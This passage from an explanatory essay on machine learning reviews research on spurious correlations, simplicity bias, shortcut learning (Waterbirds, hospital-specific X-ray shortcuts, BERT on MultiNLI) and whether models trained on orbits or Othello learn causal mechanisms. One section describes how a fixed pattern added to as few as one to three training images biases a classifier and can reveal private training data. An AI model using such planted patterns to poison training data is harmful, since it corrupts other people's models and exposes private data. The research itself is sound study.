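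One option is to weight functions by the length of their descriptions, so that a function that takes K bits to describe gets a weight of about 2^(−K). For the same five-point margin and 99% certainty as before, a 10-bit function needs about 2,300 examples and a 1,000-bit function needs about 140,000. Wilson argues that very flexible networks can predict well because training tends to produce functions with short descriptions, even though the networks can represent almost anything. Researchers have used the compressed size of trained language models to obtain meaningful guarantees even for models with billions of parameters. These guarantees also apply only to data like the training data.

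Networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues gave small networks random weights and recorded their outputs over a grid of inputs. They measured how rapidly the outputs varied and how much a compression program could shorten the list of outputs. Almost all the networks computed simple functions if their neurons used ReLU, the common rule from the XOR task that passes on only positive totals. Complex functions were possible but required a precise combination of weights that random sampling was very unlikely to produce.

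Making the networks wider did not change their typical complexity, though it increased the range of functions they could learn. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, favoured simpler functions. Replacing ReLU with a sine function favoured more complex ones, especially with large weights. The pattern also held for GPT-2, an early language model. Before training, it produced fairly repetitive sequences, and changing its activation function changed how repetitive they were.

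Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, compared this preference for simple functions with the number of functions at each level of complexity. There are about twice as many descriptions of K + 1 bits as of K bits, so a method that picked functions with equal probability would almost always return a very complex one. But they found that in networks that learn yes-or-no functions, the bias towards each simple function exactly offsets the growth in the number of complex ones. They combined the architecture's bias with how well functions fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would find.

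### Architecture or gradient descent?

The results for random weights show that gradient descent is not the only source of simplicity bias. In an earlier experiment, other researchers drew network weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. These networks predicted new examples well. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with a different loss, but not when they replaced the network with one designed to have no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Gradient descent could train this network, but the trained versions were practically useless for new examples.

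They also trained networks on handwritten digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour indicated the label. Networks whose architecture favoured simple functions relied on the colour. When the researchers adjusted the neurons to favour functions of medium complexity, the networks made better use of the digit. Increasing the complexity beyond a certain point made them worse at recognising digits.

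Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for neuron rules that suit particular tasks. One task used pictures that joined a digit to a photograph, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. Networks with ReLU again relied on the digit. Networks with a different rule, trained by the same kind of gradient descent, relied more on the photograph. However, the researchers found this rule by testing networks on pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the search used information that the training pictures did not contain. Even with the new rule, networks returned to relying more on the digit if training went on long enough.

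The architecture makes some functions far more common than others among possible weight settings, and the drift during long training fits the evidence that gradient descent also affects the outcome. The search found rules similar to those developers already use for ordinary image classification, but for regression and tabular data it found rules that led to more complex functions and better predictions. Simplicity bias is therefore not best for every task.

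Besides description length and rapid variation, simplicity can be measured by the number of parts that have to be considered together. *Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata* tested networks on patterns from many kinds of artificial physics, with properties such as local interaction switched on or off, and reports that this number predicts surprisingly well whether a network can learn a pattern. By this measure, a causal mechanism in which each part depends on only a few others would be relatively easy to learn, but so would many shortcuts.

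### Does simplicity favour causes?

In the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's essay, one reader argued that larger models will lose their causal confusions because they compress data better. In this argument, a true mechanism saves more space than a spurious correlation because it can account for many observations at once, as the law of gravity does for the orbits of all the planets. As compression improves, fewer solutions can compress the data as well, and the true causal structure remains among them. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that problems such as vision are so hard that an easy solution is probably a shortcut. It therefore treats the success of a very small network as a warning that the data contain a shortcut.

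The two views can be compared using the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures that they already have. You first send a prediction rule and then whatever they need to correct its predictions. With the best coding, a label to which the rule gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

length of the rule + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ ∣ xᵢ),

and the principle favours the rule with the smallest total.

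Suppose that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe, plus 0.30 bits per example to correct its errors, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5%. The causal rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but only 0.05 bits per example to correct. For 1,000 examples, the shortcut needs 310 bits in total and the causal rule needs 1,050. Both need 1,198 bits at 3,960 examples, and beyond that the causal rule needs fewer. For 10,000 examples, the causal rule needs 1,500 bits and the shortcut needs 3,010.

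The result depends on how often the shortcut fails in training. Suppose the causal rule never makes a mistake, so it needs only its 1,000 bits. The shortcut still needs 10 bits, plus the bits required to correct its errors.

| Share of training examples where the shortcut fails | Examples needed before the causal rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,100 |
| 5% | about 3,500 |
| 1% | about 12,000 |
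| 0.1% | about 87,000 |
| none | never |

If the shortcut never fails in training, its description stays 990 bits shorter than the causal rule's, however many examples there are. Better compression would then make a model more likely to use the shortcut. The reader's argument holds only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the training data or the causal rule is at least as short as the shortcut.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks switch between features in this way. They trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's shape always predicted the label, while its colour matched the label in 75% of training examples. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more.

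The theory also predicts an upper limit. In a second test, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that the shape could predict only 85% of them. The colour always matched the label after flipping, but which colour went with which label depended on which of two environments the picture came from. The only clue to the environment was a column of pixels with one of 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised which patterns belonged to which environment could use the colour to predict every label. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns and colours, which would fail in a new environment. When there were more patterns, the networks needed more data before they switched.

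In the earlier example with bits, a third rule might take 20,000 bits to describe and add 0.01 bits per example. Its total would fall below the causal rule's after 475,000 examples, so the causal rule would have the lowest total only between 3,960 and 475,000 examples. More data would help at first and then do harm. This is possible only because features of the environment improve the prediction, as the background did when the animal's shape was noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression.

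Across all their settings, Marty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed number of examples at which networks switched. This close match is less surprising given how they measured a rule's length. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra loss until training converged, so a short rule is by definition one that a network learns from few examples. The result shows that learning speed for separate features predicts which one a network will use when they compete, but not that causal rules are short. The real networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump.

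Sometimes compression gives no reason to prefer either causal direction. In the exercise example, "exercise improves mood" and "a good mood gets people to exercise" both need one slope and two variances, and these values are the same in both directions. The two descriptions are therefore equally long, and they fit the records equally well.

This changes if the records also come from the second city, where exercise varies more. With exercise as the cause, four numbers describe both cities: one slope, one noise variance and the variance of exercise in each city. With mood as the cause, it takes six, because the slope and both variances differ between the cities. The causal description is now shorter. If the cities instead differed only in how exercise affects mood, both directions could need separate numbers for each city, and this advantage could disappear.

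## Do trained networks lack the reliable features or fail to use them?

A network that mislabels a cow on a beach may be unable to recognise a cow's shape, or it may recognise the shape but give more weight to the sand. Both networks make the same mistake, but the second needs a much smaller repair. To tell the two apart, researchers first check that the network relies on a spurious feature, then examine what its inner layers compute.

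### Testing at a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana.

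Much of the first score probably came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. In the pooled data, about 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one is right when the two X-rays come from the expected hospitals, and amounts to a coin toss when they come from the same one. Its AUC is

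0.915 × 0.80 + ½ (0.915 × 0.20 + 0.085 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86,

although it ignores the lungs entirely. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. A network could easily have learned it, since another of their networks identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital no longer helped, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

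A lower score at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different equipment or different ways of labelling the X-rays. The researchers therefore selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise.

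Medical systems still lose accuracy when they are used at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that specificity, the share of healthy patients a system correctly clears, fell by up to 24% at outside sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, stayed above 85% in most of these tests.

### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

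Editing the input gives more direct evidence because it intervenes on the feature itself. For the SpuriVerse questions, Yang and colleagues generated pictures of the same kind of scene with and without the misleading object, such as the umbrella in sunshine. They kept only the questions on which at least one model's accuracy differed by 30 points or more between the two sets of pictures. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) examines how a network's predictions shift when the frame around an X-ray changes.

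*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied the idea to language. In MultiNLI, the test with pairs of sentences, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. In the training set, it follows in 2,158 such pairs and doesn't in 261. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues generated pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

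They tested BERT and three older models, all far weaker than current ones. BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On pairs where such shortcuts fail, the models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object were swapped.

Another researcher had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it could probably tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data had done too little to make it use this knowledge when judging inferences. They then enlarged the training set by about 8% with 30,000 generated pairs, and most of the models did very well on new pairs of the same kinds. The models improved on only some of the sentence types left out of the added pairs.

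More recent models can also answer questions about pictures without using the picture. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Clinicians selected 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal that should be impossible to answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of them correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original options had therefore helped it pick the right answer, perhaps because the models had seen the published questions during training.

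In another test, Gu and colleagues left the text of 40 questions unchanged but replaced the image with one that matched a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Both models still chose the option that matched the new image far more often than they would have by guessing, so they were using the images as well as the shortcuts.

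### Waterbirds

Testing each group separately is the usual approach when researchers already know the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests or of lakes and the sea. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background:

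| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM classified every training picture correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% when each group was weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Water birds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a network could get all of them wrong and still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

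Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, the hair-colour task. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO little to correct. With a penalty on large weights, strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With the same penalty, ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because minimising average loss favours the larger groups when the network can't fit every example.

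### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, so its success doesn't show where the problem was. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, isolated the last layer, which is a linear classifier applied to the values computed by the earlier layers. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original, unbalanced data.
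2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. For a picture x, the frozen layers return a list of numbers, e(x).
3. Take labelled pictures that were not in the training set. Keep all those from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer, w·e(x) + b, to these pictures, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Do this for ten random balanced selections and average the weights.

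The frozen layers compute the same numbers as before, so the new layer can use only information they already provided. The table compares the networks before and after this change. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a word such as "never", which often occurs in sentences that contradict each other.

| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
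| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On three of the data sets, the results were within 1.5 points of the best reported for group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. On MultiNLI, they were three points lower. Average accuracy fell on all four, since the spurious features help with the majority groups.

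Another of their tests replaced the background of the test pictures with plain grey instead of changing the last layer. The network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. For a network trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained only on birds on grey did little better, with 95.5%.

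Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's output for a Waterbirds picture is roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 in favour of "water bird" and the forest behind it adds 3 in favour of "land bird", the network outputs "land bird". Without the forest, it outputs "water bird". These networks therefore recognised the birds and used them to classify the pictures, but the background could outweigh them.

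### Where the features come from

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares the features that different training methods produce by refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's changed from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six data sets, none of the methods designed to protect small groups beat ERM by more than one or two points after both had their last layers refitted. These methods had mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features rather than the features themselves.

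Architecture and pretraining made a much bigger difference. Izmailov and colleagues tried 78 combinations of the two on Waterbirds, and those with the best ordinary accuracy generally had the best worst-group accuracy after refitting. Networks that started from random weights did poorly. Stronger weight penalties and earlier stopping often improved the original last layer but did not consistently improve the features.

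Pretraining also weakens Waterbirds as evidence about ERM. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group when the researchers fitted just its last layer. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer, accuracy rose to 92.9%. For a larger network whose pretraining pictures included many of the same kinds of bird, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Most of the ability to recognise the birds therefore came from other photographs, so these results are little evidence of what a network learns when it trains only on data with the spurious correlation.

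Refitting the last layer rarely helped networks detect collapsed lungs in a set of chest X-rays. Most of the positive X-rays show a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network that relies on drains will miss untreated patients. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features well. But refitting would also fail if the frozen layers contained too little information about untreated collapsed lungs.

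### When the reliable feature is missing or unused

To rule out pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each picture showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the data set. When the top half always matched the label in training, the network again relied completely on the top half, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen features could still tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. When the top half did not match the label in 1% of the training pictures, the classifier could tell all three pairs apart.

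Whether the network lacks the reliable feature thus depends on how complex that feature is and whether the training data contain any exceptions. The theory of suppressed features also predicts that a few exceptions matter a lot.

The linear classifier shows that the values in the frozen layers differ between coats and dresses, but the network's original last layer may not have used that difference. This is quite possible, since the digit determined the answer whenever the two halves conflicted. The test with grey backgrounds is stronger evidence because it uses the original last layer.

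Retraining the last layer also has only a limited effect on some biases. Image networks often classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. In one such test, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures without their usual textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

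Finally, the method needs balanced data, which people can collect only if they know which feature is spurious. Balancing birds across backgrounds would not stop a network from relying on a photographer's watermark that nobody had noticed.

Large models that take images and text can also fail to apply useful information they have. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe any misleading features in a picture and then answer without relying on them. This raised its accuracy on the original SpuriVerse pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of guessing, and on the generated ones from 42.9% to 58.1%. The prompt did not change the weights, so the model must already have been able to extract the information behind the extra correct answers.

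The researchers got a larger improvement by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on types of misleading feature that were absent from this training, but its overall performance on ordinary questions dropped by about 14 points. Developers have since released much stronger models than either of these.

### Patterns in one to three examples

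Waterbirds contains thousands of pictures that support its spurious correlation, but a network can learn a spurious correlation from far fewer. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. They then added it to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. When the pattern was random noise covering the whole image, adding it to one to three of the 50,000 or more training images was enough for a clear effect. Small patterns confined to one part of the image generally had less influence.

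The networks' accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. The problem can also expose private data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri describe a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier became more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for anyone pictured against pink, which could reveal to an outsider that this picture was in the training data.

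Balancing the groups can't solve this, because only one class has marked images and there are none from other classes to show more often. Adding random noise to the training images and penalizing large weights each reduced the effect, but limiting the size of the gradients did not.

### Rebalancing the training data

When the groups are known and each has some examples, balance may matter most at the start of training. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) first train a network on a small subset with equally sized groups, then add the remaining data in random portions. For Waterbirds, the balanced subset can contain at most 224 pictures, 56 from each of the four groups. The method improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over the best earlier method.

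Their reason for starting this way comes from an analysis of a two-layer network. If a share α of the examples belongs to the majority, and the spurious and reliable features have strengths βₛ and β_c in the input, the network learns the spurious feature first when

β_c³ < βₛ³ (2α − 1).

The spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than the reliable one when α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, but about 71% stronger when α = 0.6. With equal groups, the right-hand side is zero and the condition can't hold. The analysis covers only the early part of training from random weights, when the network has barely learned the reliable feature, so it doesn't contradict the finding that fully trained or pretrained networks often contain that feature.

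Both last-layer refitting and this method require group labels. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) try to find the right examples without them. They first train a network with extra weight on the examples with the lowest loss, so that it mostly learns the background. They then freeze this network and add the logarithms of its predicted probabilities to the outputs of a second network while training the second. Examples that the background already explains contribute little to the second network's training, so it mostly learns the birds.

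Each picture then has two scores, its average loss in the first network and its average loss in the second. A high first score suggests that the picture belongs to a minority group. Fazla and Hashemi select these pictures first, then add others whose second scores range from low (easy) to high (hard), until they have 10% of the training set. For Waterbirds, that is about 480 pictures, twice as many as the two minority groups contain together.

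Training an ordinary network on this selection instead of all the data raised its worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% and lowered its average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. On a set of coloured digits in which the colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%. Comparisons with other papers are less reliable, because the reported worst-group accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 81.2%.

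The method still has to assume that a network learns the spurious feature sooner than the reliable one. This assumption did not hold in the staircase task of Qiu and colleagues.

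## Do models trained only to predict find the mechanism behind the data?

Suppose an astronomer has recorded the Earth's position every week for years and wants to forecast where it will be next month. One method is to fit an ellipse to the records and continue along it. Another is to calculate the sun's pull at the Earth's current position, work out how this changes the Earth's velocity, and repeat in small steps. As long as nothing disturbs the orbit, the two forecasts agree.

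Now suppose a forward push makes the Earth move 10% faster. The ellipse fitted to the old records stays the same, so its forecasts are wrong from then on. The push is an intervention on the velocity and leaves the law of gravity unchanged, so the calculation with gravity still works once we enter the new velocity. If we treat the present orbit as a circle, the Earth moves onto an ellipse that reaches 1.53 times its present distance from the sun, and a year lasts about 520 days. Accurate forecasts of undisturbed orbits therefore can't show which of the two calculations a network performs.

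### A transformer trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn that law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of simulated planet positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

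The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and under Newton's laws it determines everything that happens next. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this would also rely on the state when it learned a new task from a few examples. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a random linear function of the state and calculate its value for a small set of orbits.
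2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these values.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 functions, then calculate how far apart the answers for any two orbits were on average.

Two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer every time. The transformer often gave them different answers, and it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

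The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces as training data, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned the network on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its answers. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as

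F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

A model that received the true state led to the correct law in every sample.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a record of positions contains little information about one of the two masses in Newton's formula. But the distance from the sun can be calculated from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave it out. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the answers follow no simple rule. The strange formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but they don't show that it had learned some other law.

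### Why the orbit model missed the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a token for the interval instead of the coordinate's numerical value. Each token is a symbol with its own list of 768 adjustable numbers. These lists start out random, so before training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for two distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

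The network learned only roughly which coordinates the tokens represent. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a linear formula that predicts some quantity from a network's internal values. The best probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens with an R² of about 0.86. On the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds, which makes it difficult to calculate a force that depends on distance.

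In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, the shortfall from a perfect map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network's predictions become its next inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the best amount of noise, numbers gave more accurate predictions than tokens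 for every amount of data they tried.

But the network still predicted like Kepler, using the shape of the ellipse. Changing the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can use, changed this. The table shows how accurately linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal values.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
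|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's law explains why two positions have this effect. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, measured from the sun, then for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the effect of gravity. GM is a constant that depends on the sun's mass. A network given only two positions must therefore calculate something close to the force to predict well. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, which gives better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise.

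The network with two positions should also predict well after the push. Once both positions are from after the push, its input looks like that of any other orbit, and the Earth's new ellipse has a shape and relative size within the range of the training data. The network with a hundred positions would get a mixture of two ellipses, which was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in unfamiliar situations.

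The three changes build different amounts of physics into the network. Adding noise requires no knowledge of physics, and using numbers gives the network only information about which positions are close together. Limiting the context to two positions builds in much more, namely that nothing before the previous position matters. This holds because Newton's law is a second-order differential equation. Two positions were also enough only because all the training orbits had the same central mass. If that mass had varied, two positions would have shown how fast a planet was moving but not how strongly its sun was pulling it. The network did learn from the data that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because none of the three changes built that in.

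Researchers studying a phenomenon whose laws are unknown would not know what context length to choose. They could not find the right one by comparing prediction errors, because the network that fitted ellipses had the lower error.

### A proof that training can find dependencies

The orbit experiments show that a network can miss a simple mechanism, but in other tasks gradient descent provably finds the structure that produced the data. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on at most one earlier symbol, its parent. The same graph determines the parent positions in every sequence, but the rule that turns a parent into its child changes from one sequence to the next.

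For example, each even position might depend on the position before it, its parent. In the sequence 3 7 1 4 3 7 1, the rule turns 3 into 7 and 1 into 4, so the next symbol should be 4. To predict this, the network has to pair each symbol with its parent, find earlier parents that match the last symbol, and copy the symbol that depended on them. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to do this when trained by gradient descent. Its first layer's weights learn to reproduce the graph.

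The proof shows that the gradient for each pair of positions measures how much information one symbol contains about the other. If A affects C only through B, A can't contain more information about C than B does. Each position therefore has its largest gradient with its parent, and gradient descent strengthens that connection. In experiments, transformers also recovered graphs in which symbols had several parents.

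This is a causal graph, but the task supplies the assumptions needed to find it. Every arrow points forward in time, and the network sees all the symbols. If position 1 were the parent of positions 2 and 3 and we hid it, position 2 would contain the most information about position 3, and the same process would connect the two, just as a network without weather data connects shorts with ice cream.

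### Hidden common causes in small transformers

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) criticises experiments of this kind because a symbol's position reveals its causal role. In the paper's own task, a parent variable is + or − with equal probability, and each of its two children matches it with probability p. The three values appear as symbols in random order, so the network often has to predict a child before it has seen the parent. The task uses three families of symbols, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

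If p is 0.8 and we have seen only one child, which is +, the parent is + with 80% probability. If we have seen both children, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% when both are + and 50% when they disagree. For one family, the researchers removed from training every case where the network would have to predict the parent after seeing both children. They trained 45 networks with about 4,000 weights each. On the removed cases, the networks predicted much better than chance, though they underestimated how much a second matching child adds to the evidence.

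Mohammadpour and Franke then found a direction in the networks' internal values that represented the evidence about the parent. When they changed the values along this direction, the predictions for the parent and the unseen child changed together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. For p = 0.8, for example, a network that gives the parent an 80% chance of being + should give the unseen child a 68% chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This is stronger evidence than a linear probe provides, because it shows that the networks use the represented variable when they predict.

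However, the intervention changed the network, not the process that produced the data. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the parent's exact causal role can't be recovered from this task. As with the shorts and the beach kiosk, the graph Child 1 ← Parent → Child 2 is Markov equivalent to Child 1 → Parent → Child 2. If someone set the first child to +, the second child would have a 50% chance of being + under the first graph and a 68% chance under the other.

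Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained transformers on sequences that ended with the correct answer to a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The transformers learned to answer such questions for new sequences. Because the training data included the answers, this is not evidence about models trained only on what actually happened.

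### Board games

In a game such as Othello, the moves so far completely determine the board, so there are no hidden causes. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) examined transformers that other researchers had trained to predict the next move, using records of about 132,000 Othello games and 2.9 million chess games. The training data contained no boards or rules. Earlier work had shown that a linear classifier could reconstruct the Othello board from the network's internal values.

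The board is only the current state of the game, and the mechanism is the rules by which moves change it. Rohekar and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of random legal moves, which people trying to win would not play. The Othello network still predicted a legal next move 95% of the time on average, so it must have learned something close to the rules and not just the habits of human players.

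They also derived a causal graph for each sequence from the network's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier move affects its output. In Othello, one move can make another possible by flipping a disc. The networks chose legal moves more often when the attention weights gave a clearer graph. However, Rohekar and colleagues note that attention weights capture associations, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Inferring causes from them requires assumptions such as faithfulness.

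Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello did not rely on the state of the board when learning new tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a transformer on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.708 for one that had never trained on Othello.

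Networks fine-tuned to predict the board itself often got it wrong, but the boards they predicted still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Networks trained on next moves therefore seem to group together boards that allow the same moves. This fits the training objective, since differences between such boards don't affect which moves are legal next. The network can play legally with an incomplete representation of the board, but it has to learn more for tasks such as counting the discs.

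### Disturbing the weather

AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, and researchers can test them with disturbances whose effects are known from physics. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on data from 1979 to 2017, in this way. They held the average conditions for a season steady and added a local disturbance. They expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled this out.

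The disturbances spread from where they started, much as theory predicts. In one test, the researchers added an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere but left out the winds that normally circle it. After an hour in the model, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next five hours the wind turned clockwise until it blew almost around the low, as it should in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. In another test, weak low-pressure areas over the Atlantic faded while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a strong low faded too.

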